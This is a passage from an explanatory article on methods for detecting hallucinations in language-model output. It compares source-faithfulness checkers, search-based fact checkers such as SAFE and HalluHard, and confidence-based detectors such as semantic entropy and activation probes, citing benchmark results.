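Twelve detectors scored between 45% and 58% in balanced accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo came first with 57.7%, HHEM-2.1 scored 55.7%, and three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50.5% and 55.0%. The scores are low partly because the summaries were selected for disagreement between detectors, and when detectors disagree, some of them must be wrong. But MiniCheck wasn't used in the selection and still did little better than guessing. Long documents weren't the cause, since most passages had fewer than 400 words.

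*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that FaithJudge, a later method from Vectara, reached 84.0% on FaithBench with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. FaithJudge gives the judge other summaries of the same article in which people have already marked the hallucinations. This works well for a leaderboard that reuses its articles, but the result may not carry over to a new document whose summaries nobody has annotated.

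Vectara has run a public leaderboard that uses HHEM to estimate how often language models hallucinate in summaries. Bao and colleagues ranked ten models by human labels instead and got a similar order, with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo in the top two places in both rankings. Like the automated FActScore, HHEM can therefore rank models roughly correctly despite its errors on individual texts, but its hallucination rates are less trustworthy than its rankings.

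Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding uses longer documents, of up to 32,000 tokens. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the original version had 1,719 examples from fields such as law, medicine and finance, and three judge models from different companies. According to *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), the judges first disqualify any response that doesn't fulfill the user's request. Otherwise, a model could score well by copying one safe sentence. They then accept a response only if the document supports all of it, so the score is the share of responses accepted, not the share of claims supported.

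Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, present a new version with better judges and combine it with tests of memory, web search and image questions. These are some of the results from December 2025:

| Model | Grounding in a document | Average of all four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 51.3% |
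| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 49.4% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 52.0% |

Newer models weren't always more faithful. Gemini 3 Pro did best overall but worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at staying within a document, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. These results show that a model's general ability is a poor guide to its faithfulness, but they don't describe current error rates, because developers have since replaced all of these models. The scores are lower than the original version's top score of 83.6%, but the judges changed, so the drop doesn't mean that models got worse.

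### True additions and reasonable inferences

Checkers disagree partly because "supported" can mean different things. A strict checker should flag an addition that is true but absent from the source, like the year in the summary of the London election. A language model used as a judge may accept the addition because it matches what the model learned in training, so the prompt should restrict it to the source.

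FaithBench uses a separate label, "benign", for additions that a reader would accept or welcome. Counting them can change which model looks better. About 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained an unwanted hallucination, which put it fourth of the ten models. Also counting summaries with benign or questionable hallucinations raised its rate to 84% and moved it down to a tie for seventh.

Inferences are harder to classify than additions. One abstract in George and Stuhlmüller's study reported that immigration had reduced waiting times for outpatient referrals. A summary added that policies affecting population could therefore influence waiting times. GPT-4 called this a reasonable inference but flagged it because the abstract didn't state it. Flagging it was correct under the researchers' strict definition. The SciHal experts were less consistent, sometimes accepting claims that a source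 only implied and sometimes requiring an explicit statement.

Even specialists disagree about questionable summaries. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, FaithBench's annotators scored 0.75 on summaries that were either fully consistent or clearly hallucinated. Including questionable summaries as a separate class lowered agreement to 0.58. Both figures were measured after a round of discussion. Before that, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. Because people disagree about the labels, no checker can match human labels much more closely than people match each other.

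It helps to write down rules for the common cases before checking starts. For a contract, the rule might allow arithmetic and unit conversions but no background knowledge. For a news summary, it might allow background facts but require checking them separately against outside evidence. Claims that rest on an inference can have their own label, so that reviewers see them without treating them as errors.

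The rule shouldn't count a lack of evidence as support. DeepEval, another evaluation toolkit, scores faithfulness as the absence of claims that contradict the source. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers written without any source scored 0.978 on this measure because they had nothing to contradict, while answers written from retrieved passages scored only about 0.90.

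### Choosing a checker

For a source of a page or two, a good default is to give a strong language model the full text and one claim at a time, and ask it to judge whether the text supports the claim and quote the passage it relies on. A reviewer can then check the judgment against the quote in seconds. A trained checker such as MiniCheck is a reasonable alternative when there are thousands of claims or the text can't leave the user's own computers.

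With a long source, retrieving several relevant passages for each claim and judging them together works better than checking one sentence at a time or giving the whole text a single score. One sentence may contain only half of the evidence, and an overall score can hide a local error. Overlapping the passages reduces the risk of splitting up sentences that need to be read together. Claims that something is absent are an exception, because no individual passage can show, for example, that a contract contains no termination fee. The judge has to read the whole contract to check such a claim.

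Tables need different treatment from prose. Most of the tests above use prose, so the advice here is based on how the methods work. A row without its column headings is a list of numbers, so a program should first rewrite each row as a sentence that includes the headings and units. If a claim says sales rose by 12% and the table doesn't give that percentage, checking it may require a calculation from two cells, which ordinary code can do more reliably than an entailment model.

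On a tight budget, a small checker can screen every claim and pass the ones it flags to a stronger model. The stronger model can correct false alarms but not missed errors, because it never receives the claims that the small checker wrongly accepts. Checking a random sample of the accepted claims gives an estimate of how many errors get through.

A more elaborate system isn't always worth the effort. Cherif built one that estimates the risk of each answer and sends about 40% of answers to a cheap entailment check. It cut costs by a factor of about 1.7 compared with using the best method on every answer, but its discrimination score was 0.634, down from the best method's 0.688. Comparing five answers to the same question every time scored slightly better than Cherif's system.

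## Checking claims against the open web

When someone asks a chatbot about Marie Curie's life, there is usually no source document to compare the answer with, so the checker has to find the evidence itself. It then tests factuality rather than faithfulness. Searching also introduces a new source of error, because a checker that reads every page correctly can still give the wrong verdict if the search misses the right page or returns a bad one.

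### Searching for one claim at a time

The best-known method of this kind is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, together with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that call for long, detailed answers. FActScore could check each biography against one Wikipedia page, but no single page covers everything in an answer to a LongFact prompt.

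The last claim in the Curie response shows how SAFE works. The original sentence has "She" as its subject, so after the split a language model rewrites the claim as "Marie Curie died in 1936" so that it makes sense alone. The model then decides whether the claim is relevant to the user's question and sets it aside if not. For a relevant claim, it writes a Google query and reads the top three snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each result. It then writes another query based on the results so far, up to five queries in total. Finally, it reasons in writing about all the snippets and labels the claim supported or not supported.

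The wording of a search query affects which sources it finds. A search for "Marie Curie died 1936" favors pages that contain that year, which might include pages about her daughter Irène, who joined the French government in 1936. "Marie Curie date of death" is a better query because it doesn't presuppose an answer. It should lead to sources such as the Nobel Foundation's biography, which gives the date as July 4, 1934.

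The checker still has to confirm that the page is about the right person and that the two dates can't both be true. Here they can't, because both are given as the date of her death, so the right verdict is "contradicted". If a second source seems necessary, a newspaper obituary from July 1934 would be better than another modern biography. Another biography might have copied its date from the same place as the first, but a newspaper would not have reported her death in 1934 if she had lived until 1936.

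SAFE would label this claim "not supported", the same label it gives to claims it finds nothing about. That is enough to compute a score, but an editor who wants to correct the year also needs to know that a source contradicts the claim, and which one.

### Whether SAFE is better than people

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with the crowd workers who had labeled the FActScore biographies. The two agreed on 72% of 16,011 facts. The researchers then checked a random sample of 100 disagreements themselves, using the whole web. They sided with SAFE in 76 cases and with the crowd workers in 19. SAFE cost $0.19 per response, compared with $4 for the crowd workers.

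If the sample is representative and SAFE and the crowd workers were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was correct on about 93% of the facts and the workers on about 77%. Both figures are upper limits, because the researchers didn't recheck the facts on which the two agreed.

The comparison also favored SAFE because the crowd workers had checked the facts against Wikipedia, while the researchers used the whole web to settle disagreements. Min and colleagues had already found that some facts that Wikipedia didn't support had support elsewhere. A worker who correctly reported that Wikipedia didn't support such a fact would count as wrong here.

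The first version of the paper called SAFE's performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, objected that the word might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. The comparison included no professional fact-checkers, who would telephone a source, look for the original document and notice when a website is unreliable. The result supports using SAFE in place of crowd workers for large-scale scoring, but it is weak evidence that SAFE can replace an expert on a medical or legal question.

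### When the response cites its own sources

Citations show a checker where to look, but they also need to be checked. The cited source may not exist, like the cases cited in *Mata v. Avianca*, or it may exist but not support the claim, like the Japanese railway's press release cited in the KPMG report. A program can often catch an invented source by looking up its title in a catalog, but checking whether a real source supports a claim requires reading it.

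HalluHard, a benchmark from February 2026, measures both problems. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and coding. In each conversation, a second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions. Except on coding questions, the tested model's prompt requires a citation in every sentence that relies on an outside source.

A program then extracts the claims that have citations. It skips expressions of uncertainty, so a model isn't penalized for admitting that it doesn't know. It also skips statements without a citation, so a model isn't penalized for uncited falsehoods either. To limit the cost, the designers used 100 opening questions from each of the three citation-based subjects and sampled five claims from each response, for at most 1,500 claims per subject.

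For each sampled claim, a language model acting as judge searches the web and decides whether it needs to search again for more evidence. Unlike SAFE, it can open the full text of a source, including PDFs, and pick out the relevant passages. It first checks that the source exists and matches every detail in the citation. Then it checks that the source supports everything the response attributes to it, and fails the claim if the support is only partial.

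Coding responses need a different procedure. If a response defines its own function and then uses it, a web search for the function's name will find nothing, and the checker may conclude that the model hallucinated it. GPT-5-mini therefore checks the whole response for software packages that don't exist, wrong installation instructions and misused functions. A response with any such error counts as hallucinated.

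### What full texts add

To test the judge, two people separately labeled whether sources supported the claims in ten responses to research questions. The judge agreed with their labels 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The two people agreed with each other slightly more often than either program agreed with them. The comparison covered about 120 claims, so the gap between the programs is roughly seven claims.

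SAFE got some cases wrong that HalluHard's judge got right, and HalluHard attributes about half of these errors to SAFE's lack of full text. For example, one response cited a 2016 review article on leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, for the claim that they could affect a rare type of particle decay. SAFE found only snippets that described the article in general terms, and it rejected the claim. HalluHard's judge opened the article and found the passage that supported the claim.

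In a second test, a person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims. The reviewer agreed with 94% of the verdicts on whether the source existed as cited and 86% of those on whether it supported the claim. These figures may be slightly too high because the reviewer reviewed the judge's verdicts rather than labeling the claims from scratch.

The judge was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. It rejected a reference to a physics article because the response gave the pages as 637–644 and the article ends on page 645. It also rejected a correct citation of *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice* because it found the ruling online but couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers. But it accepted a response's citation of a trademark ruling about the name "Fish-Fri" as authority for a general rule about puns and double meanings, though the human reviewer found no such rule in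 the ruling.

Some of these disagreements come from different standards for what counts as support, rather than different readings of the source. One response cited the psychologist Carol Dweck's 2006 book for advice to guide struggling students with questions, and added examples from physics lessons. The judge flagged the claim because the examples aren't in the book, but the human labelers thought the book supported the idea well enough. The labelers also disagreed with each other about how closely a claim's wording must match its source, the same problem annotators had with reasonable inferences from a supplied document.

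### Search reduces invented sources more than unsupported claims

HalluHard's designers tested models released between August and December 2025. These are some of the hallucination rates, where lower is better:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% | 46.0% | 77.3% |
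| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.1% | 96.9% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.9% | 95.3% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% | 31.7% | 71.0% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% | 61.9% | 85.1% |

The average combines two measures, because the coding figures are shares of responses and the others are shares of claims. Web search still clearly helped a great deal with research and medicine, but it helped less reliably elsewhere. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases with search than without it, and so did Opus 4.5 on coding.

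On research questions, both types of citation failure were less common when Opus 4.5 used search. The share of its claims that failed the check on the source's existence and details fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that failed the check on content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%.

The content figures include most of the claims with bad references, because the judge's instructions treat a claim as unsupported if it can't verify the source. Subtracting one figure from the other gives a rough estimate of how many claims cited a real source that didn't support them:

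| Model | Source missing or details wrong | Real source, claim not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 45.2% |

Search removed most of GPT-5.2's bad references, but it hardly changed the share of claims that cited a real source that didn't support them. The remaining errors may be harder for readers to catch, because someone who clicks a link and finds a real paper on the right subject has little reason to read further.

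The designers suggest that the models had trouble reading the sources they found. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models couldn't open from their search results, so a model could cite a paper after seeing only its title and a snippet. They also noticed that Claude cited encyclopedic pages much more often than GPT, which more often cited research papers. So part of Claude's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to read, though a researcher might prefer the papers.

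These rates come from difficult questions that require detailed answers with citations, so they don't measure the share of falsehoods in ordinary chatbot use. The strict matching rules raise the rates, since a wrong final page number counts as a hallucination. But if a website blocks the judge, the claim doesn't count as a hallucination even if the source contradicts it, which lowers the rates.

### Long conversations, longer reasoning and obscure facts

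On the three subjects that required citations, models tended to hallucinate more in later turns. The designers argue that a model builds on its earlier mistakes because it rereads the whole conversation before each reply. In the research conversations, the share of incorrect first-turn references that came up again later ranged from about 4% for Opus 4.5 (10 of 256) to about 20% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning (34 of 166).

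Repetition on that scale can't explain the whole increase, and the follow-up questions may also have been harder. For legal cases, the model playing the user was instructed to ask something specific about precedents or principles, and specific questions tend to require more obscure facts. In coding, where later questions usually narrowed the task to fixing one function or handling one special case, the hallucination rate fell from turn to turn.

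A checker that samples only the opening reply could underestimate the errors in a long research conversation. Early references are also worth checking first, since a model may reuse a bad one.

Reasoning before answering generally reduced hallucination, but more reasoning didn't always reduce it further. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium effort and 25.7% with high effort. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level. Higher effort also produced longer answers with more sources, so readers could face more errors in total even when the rate barely changed. Opus 4.5 cited 734 different sources at low effort and 1,073 at high effort.

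The designers also ran a separate test with 350 short questions to learn when models abstain. Some questions asked about real but obscure things, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations and works shown in local galleries. Others used the same wording to ask about invented papers and artworks. Models abstained more often and hallucinated less often when the item was invented. For example, they would be more likely to make up the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar, than those of *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, which doesn't exist.

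A likely reason is that a real but obscure item has left some traces in the training data, enough for the model to recognize the name but not to get the details right. A guess then has some chance of being correct, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that ordinary scoring rewards guessing. Asking a model about a made-up person or paper is therefore a poor test of its honesty, because a model that passes can still invent details about a real but little-known person. The checker will also struggle to verify those details because few pages cover them.

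Newer models probably make fewer mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 4.2% on the company's internal hallucination benchmark, down from 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures can't be compared with GPT-5.2's 38.2%, which was measured on HalluHard. Astra also scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find facts that are hard to locate online. But a model that can find such facts may still cite the wrong source elsewhere in its report.

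### When the search finds nothing

An empty search can mean that a claim is false, that the query was bad or that the evidence isn't online. Checkers handle this differently. SAFE labels the claim "not supported". HalluHard's judge counts a reference as a hallucination if it can't verify that the source exists, but not if it finds the source and can't read the page because of a technical problem. The same response can therefore score better or worse depending on the checker's rule.

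The verdict "not enough evidence" avoids treating a failed search as proof of an error. But a failed search can still count against a claim if evidence would be easy to find were the claim true. If a response states that a serving prime minister died last week and no news site mentions it, the claim is almost certainly false. A failed search reveals very little when the claim is about the year a village bakery opened.

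Keeping a record of the checker's queries and the pages it opened lets a reviewer see whether the checker tried one badly worded search or several good ones, and whether a promising page was behind a paywall.

### When the sources are wrong or disagree

Outdated pages are a common problem because a correct page can become wrong after it is written. An article from 2022 would support the claim that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics, although Paris has hosted them since. The checker therefore needs to know both the date for which the claim is supposed to be true and the date of the evidence. A recent page should usually outweigh an older one for a claim about a current officeholder, price or law, but an old newspaper is excellent evidence for a claim about Curie's death.

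Two sources can also disagree without either being wrong. Some give Isaac Newton's birthday as December 25, 1642, and others as January 4, 1643, because England still used the Julian calendar when he was born. A checker that reads only one source might mark the other date as contradicted. Sources often disagree about death tolls or unemployment because they use different definitions or cover different periods. When the checker finds no explanation, reporting the conflict is more honest than choosing the figure with the most search results.

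Counting results is unreliable because websites copy from one another. In February 2009, someone edited the German Wikipedia to add an invented "Wilhelm" to the many first names of Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, Germany's new economics minister. Several news organizations repeated the name, and Wikipedia's editors then treated one of their articles as evidence that it was correct. A checker that searched the web that week would have found several respected publications that agreed, all relying on the same anonymous edit.

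Two sources count as independent only if neither got the information from the other or from a shared source. A program can look for signs of copying, such as identical phrases, links to the same original and later publication dates. Following the links back to an original record, such as a court's copy of a ruling or a company's own accounts, is usually better. Ten news articles about a study add little to what the study itself shows about its findings.

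Text written by language models makes this harder, because a false statement can spread in many wordings without obvious copying. It can also appear under a trusted name. Before KPMG withdrew its report on AI agents, someone checking how Swiss Federal Railways used AI could have found the report and accepted it because a major accounting firm had published it.

A further risk is that similar models wrote the page and the response. If both learned the same misconception, the page will seem to confirm the response. Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, warn of a similar echo chamber when one language model judges another's facts without outside evidence. Searching the web protects less against this problem if a model wrote the pages it returns.

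### Searching trusted sources first

To deal with unreliable pages, Haque and colleagues built a system that ranks sources before searching. It identifies the subject of a question and first searches trusted archives for that subject, such as medical or legal databases. A language model grades each page for relevance and discards the poor ones. The system then writes an answer from the remaining pages, splits the answer into claims and scores how well the pages support them. If the trusted archives don't provide enough support, it repeats the process on the open web. If that fails too, it returns an apology instead of an answer.

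The researchers tested the system on 650 questions from five benchmarks, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a personal computer. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, compared the system's answers with those Llama gave without any of these steps. The system's win rate was highest, at 83.7%, on questions about who held a role during a given period, and was 78.0% on questions about global statistics. Searching and checking therefore helped a small model with facts it was unlikely to remember. It is unclear how much of the gain came from trying trusted archives first, because the comparison was with no search.

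The system can also miss confident errors. To save time, it first answers from memory and has the model rate its own claims. If the rating is high enough, it returns the answer without searching. If the model gave a high rating to the claim that Curie died in 1936, the system would never look for the Nobel Foundation's page. Someone who wants to catch such errors should search for every claim that matters, however highly the model rates it.

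Filtering can also hide evidence. The grading step in Haque and colleagues' system is meant to remove contradictory information along with irrelevant pages. That may give the model cleaner material for writing an answer, but a checker needs pages that contradict a claim at least as much as pages that support it. It should discard pages that are off topic or unreliable, but not pages that merely contradict the claim.

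Questions with false premises remained difficult even with these safeguards, and the researchers describe overclaiming on such questions as a persistent failure. They suggest deciding, before searching, whether a question can be answered. For example, one of HalluHard's short questions asks for the official elevation of Mount Everbriar and the country that claims it as part of a national park, but the mountain doesn't exist. A checker that only looks up the elevation may find a number for some other peak, so it should first check the unstated claim that the mountain exists.

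## Detecting likely errors without outside evidence

A search may find no evidence for or against a claim, or a response may contain more claims than anyone has time to look up. Readers can still look to the model that wrote the response for warning signs. If it gives a different year each time someone asks when Marie Curie died, its answers are probably guesses, and a reader has reason to doubt them before looking up the date.

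Methods that don't use outside evidence estimate how likely an error is from how confidently or consistently a model gives an answer. They can't verify a claim, because a model can give a wrong answer confidently and consistently. A low risk score is therefore not the same as a verdict of "supported".

The methods need different kinds of access to the model. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) groups them by whether they use only the model's text, the probabilities it assigned to the tokens in that text, or its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally. Anyone can read a chatbot's text, and some companies also supply probabilities. Reading activations usually requires a model that people can download and run themselves.

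| Method | Access needed | Extra work for each response |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Text | One short question |
| Agreement between samples | Text | Several more responses, and a comparison with each |
| Semantic entropy | Text (probabilities are optional) | Several more answers, and comparisons between them |
| Activation probe | Activations | Very little, once someone has trained the probe on labeled examples |

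### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares the openings "Lionel Messi is a" and "John Smith is a". Messi is famous, so a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability. Many people are called John Smith, so the probability is spread over many professions, and the one the model picks may well be wrong.

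To score a sentence, a program calculates −ln p for each token, where p is the token's probability. The result is close to 0 for a token the model was almost certain to write and rises as p falls. Suppose each word of "Marie Curie died in 1936" is one token, the first four have a probability of 0.99, and the year has a probability of 0.3. The year scores 1.20, but the average for the sentence is only 0.25. The highest score is therefore more useful than the average for finding a single wrong detail.

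These scores take almost no extra computation, since the model computes the probabilities anyway. But a low probability can also reflect uncertainty about wording rather than facts. A model that always gives the right year may still divide its probability between "died in" and "passed away in". Using another model's probabilities also doesn't work well. When Manakul and colleagues used LLaMA's average token score to judge passages by GPT-3, the correlation with human ratings was 0.22, compared with 0.57 for GPT-3's own score.

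### Stated confidence

Asking a model how sure it is requires no special access. Kim and colleagues asked models from several families for an answer and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. The models consistently gave high scores to wrong answers, and scores near zero when they declined to answer. The scores therefore added little to what was already clear from the wording of the responses.

Li and colleagues found the same weakness when they compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets. With Llama 3.2 3B, stated confidence had an average discrimination score of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Three methods that compare several responses scored 0.68 or 0.69.

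When probabilities are available, asking the model whether its answer is true or false and reading the probability it gives to "false" works better than asking it to state its confidence. On question answering, the true-or-false question beat stated confidence for all four of the main models that Li and colleagues tested. With Qwen3 8B, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.62 for stated confidence and between 0.60 and 0.63 for the three methods that compare several responses. But on the same questions with Llama 3.2 3B, those three methods did better, scoring 0.70 or 0.71 compared with 0.68 for the true-or-false question.

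### Agreement between samples

Chatbots usually choose tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Manakul and colleagues use this variation to look for claims that change from one answer to the next. The model first writes a response with the randomness at its lowest setting, then writes 20 more with it turned up. A program compares every sentence in the first response with each of the 20 samples.

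The researchers tried five ways of making the comparison. The most accurate was to ask a language model whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average across the samples. If the model answers "no" for 14 of the 20 samples and "yes" for the other six, the statement that Curie died in 1936 scores 0.7.

They tested the method on 238 passages that GPT-3 wrote in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The table shows how closely several methods' scores for whole passages matched the annotators' ratings:

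| Method | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-3's token probabilities, best version | 0.58 |
| Finding words that are rare in the samples | 0.65 |
| Entailment model | 0.74 |
| Prompted language model | 0.78 |
| Prompted language model, with a real Wikipedia paragraph instead of samples | 0.86 |

Even simple word counts did better than GPT-3's own probabilities. But the last row shows that one paragraph of real evidence was more useful than 20 samples. GPT-3 is long obsolete. Most sentences in the test also contain errors, so the results don't show how the method would perform on a mostly accurate response.

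Sampling also takes a lot of computation. The passages had eight sentences on average, so checking one meant generating 20 more passages and making 160 judgments. But most of the benefit came from the first few samples, and the correlation was still 0.76 with only four.

Long responses cause another problem because the samples may cover different facts. If a sampled biography doesn't mention Curie's death, it doesn't support any statement about when she died. The score for a correct date then rises even though no sample contradicts it.

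### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask a specific question several times and measure how widely the meanings of the answers vary. They usually collect ten answers. A program puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer. It then computes

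H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. A more elaborate version weights the answers by their probabilities, but counting them works about as well and needs only text.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when Marie Curie died. It answers 1934 six times, 1936 three times and 1935 once. The semantic entropy is

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

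A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. With ten answers, H ranges from 0, when all agree, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when all differ.

If the model answers 1936 all ten times, there is only one group, and H = −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten correct answers also give 0, so the method can't detect a consistent error, however many answers the program collects. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and they don't expect it to catch misconceptions that a model learned in training.

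Semantic entropy also gives the same score to every answer to a question. In the example, it is 0.90 whether the response being checked contains 1934 or 1936. Comparing the response with the samples distinguishes the two answers, since seven of the ten samples disagree with 1936 and only four disagree with 1934.

The grouping step can create false alarms. "July 4, 1934" entails "1934", but not the reverse, so the program may treat them as different answers. If five answers give the full date and five give only the year, H is 0.69 even though all ten are correct. Farquhar and colleagues found this problem in answers to a question about the launch of a television service.

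Grouping also adds computation. Ten answers that all differ make 45 pairs, and checking entailment in both directions takes 90 judgments. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a statistical estimate that takes less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a small classifier to predict the entropy from the model's activations, which removes the need for repeated sampling. But even a classifier that predicted entropy perfectly would give a low score to an error the model makes consistently.

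Published results for semantic entropy vary widely. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues report an average discrimination score of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignores meaning. Li and colleagues used five answers per question and newer models, and found scores of 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering. A simple average of token probabilities scored 0.67 to 0.76 with the same models. The two studies also used different questions, so it isn't clear what caused the gap, but it's sensible to try averaging token probabilities first because it doesn't require generating extra answers.

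To check a longer text, Farquhar and colleagues first split it into claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer, such as "When did Marie Curie die?" The original model answers each question three more times, and the program computes the entropy of those answers together with the claim. Asking about each claim separately avoids comparing samples that cover different facts. The researchers tested the method on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, and it detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

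### Probes on a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that estimates the risk of an error from a model's activations. Researchers train it on text in which they have already labeled the claims true or false. Because it learns from those labels rather than from disagreement between answers, it can in principle detect an error that the model makes every time.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes for long responses. They asked models thousands of questions that call for many details, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label the names, dates, citations and similar items in the answers. Their simplest probe gives each token the probability

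p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations for that token at one layer near the end of the model. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The score for a name or date is the highest score among its tokens, because in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

This probe runs while the model is writing and doesn't change the text. A stronger version adds small sets of trainable weights, called LoRA adapters, to the model itself. These can change what the model writes, so the researchers recommend a penalty during training that keeps its output close to the original. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B:

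| Method | Discrimination, long answers | Wrong items caught, long answers | Discrimination, short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

The middle column shows how many wrong items each method caught when it also flagged 10% of the correct ones. The probes did much better than semantic entropy, but Obeso and colleagues don't consider the probes reliable enough for commercial use. When they made a model stop and abstain whenever the risk score got too high, achieving a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

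Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. A person who checked 50 of Claude's labels agreed with 84% of them. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia text as a separate test, the labeling process caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

The probes also focus on individual names, dates and citations, such as "1936" in the Curie response, so they can miss a false relation between real things. A sentence that credited Curie with another scientist's discovery would be harder to catch, because each name in it is real. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the simple formula with a small neural network, which can learn more complicated patterns, but the network still scores individual tokens.

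### Errors that survive rephrasing

Kim and colleagues tested whether detection methods find confident errors, the only errors they count as hallucinations. They first audited 91 papers and found that only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a separate task from estimating uncertainty. They also surveyed 24 researchers who had been first authors on hallucination papers. All but one thought researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four reported doing so in their own work.

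The audit found another gap. About 15% of the papers concluded that fixing errors requires outside knowledge or retraining, and most of those had never tested whether a differently worded question would get the right answer. Kim and colleagues built their own test around that possibility. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five settings for randomness. None of the variations gave a hint. They then sorted the errors into three types:

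- **Recoverable errors**, where at least one variation gets the correct answer. The researchers call these "semantic illusions", after a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two" even though they know that the ark was Noah's.
- **Persistent errors**, where every variation gets a wrong answer and the model never voices doubt. The researchers call these "confabulations". Farquhar and colleagues use the same word for almost the opposite, an error that changes from one attempt to the next, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.
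- **Expressed uncertainty**, where no variation gets the correct answer but the model voices doubt at least once.

If a model first says Marie Curie died in 1936 but correctly answers 1934 when asked "In what year did Marie Curie die?", the error is recoverable. Whether an error is labeled recoverable or persistent depends on how many paraphrases the researchers try, since one more could change the label from persistent to recoverable. About ten paraphrases were enough to make the labels fairly stable.

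A recoverable error can still be hard to fix. For the typical recoverable question, only 13% of paraphrases got the correct answer from Llama and 17% from Gemma. Someone who asks such a question in several ways and takes the most common answer could easily still be wrong.

When every instruction asked for an answer, 36% of the errors were persistent, 62% were recoverable and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", the persistent share fell to 4%, the recoverable share was 64% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. Most of the persistent errors were therefore on questions where the model would express doubt if allowed to.

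The researchers then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven of the detectors rely on uncertainty, and the table shows their average results. A higher score means the detector rates a hallucination as more likely.

| | Persistent errors | Recoverable errors | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, answer required | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
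| Average score, "I don't know" allowed | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed, answer required | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed, "I don't know" allowed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

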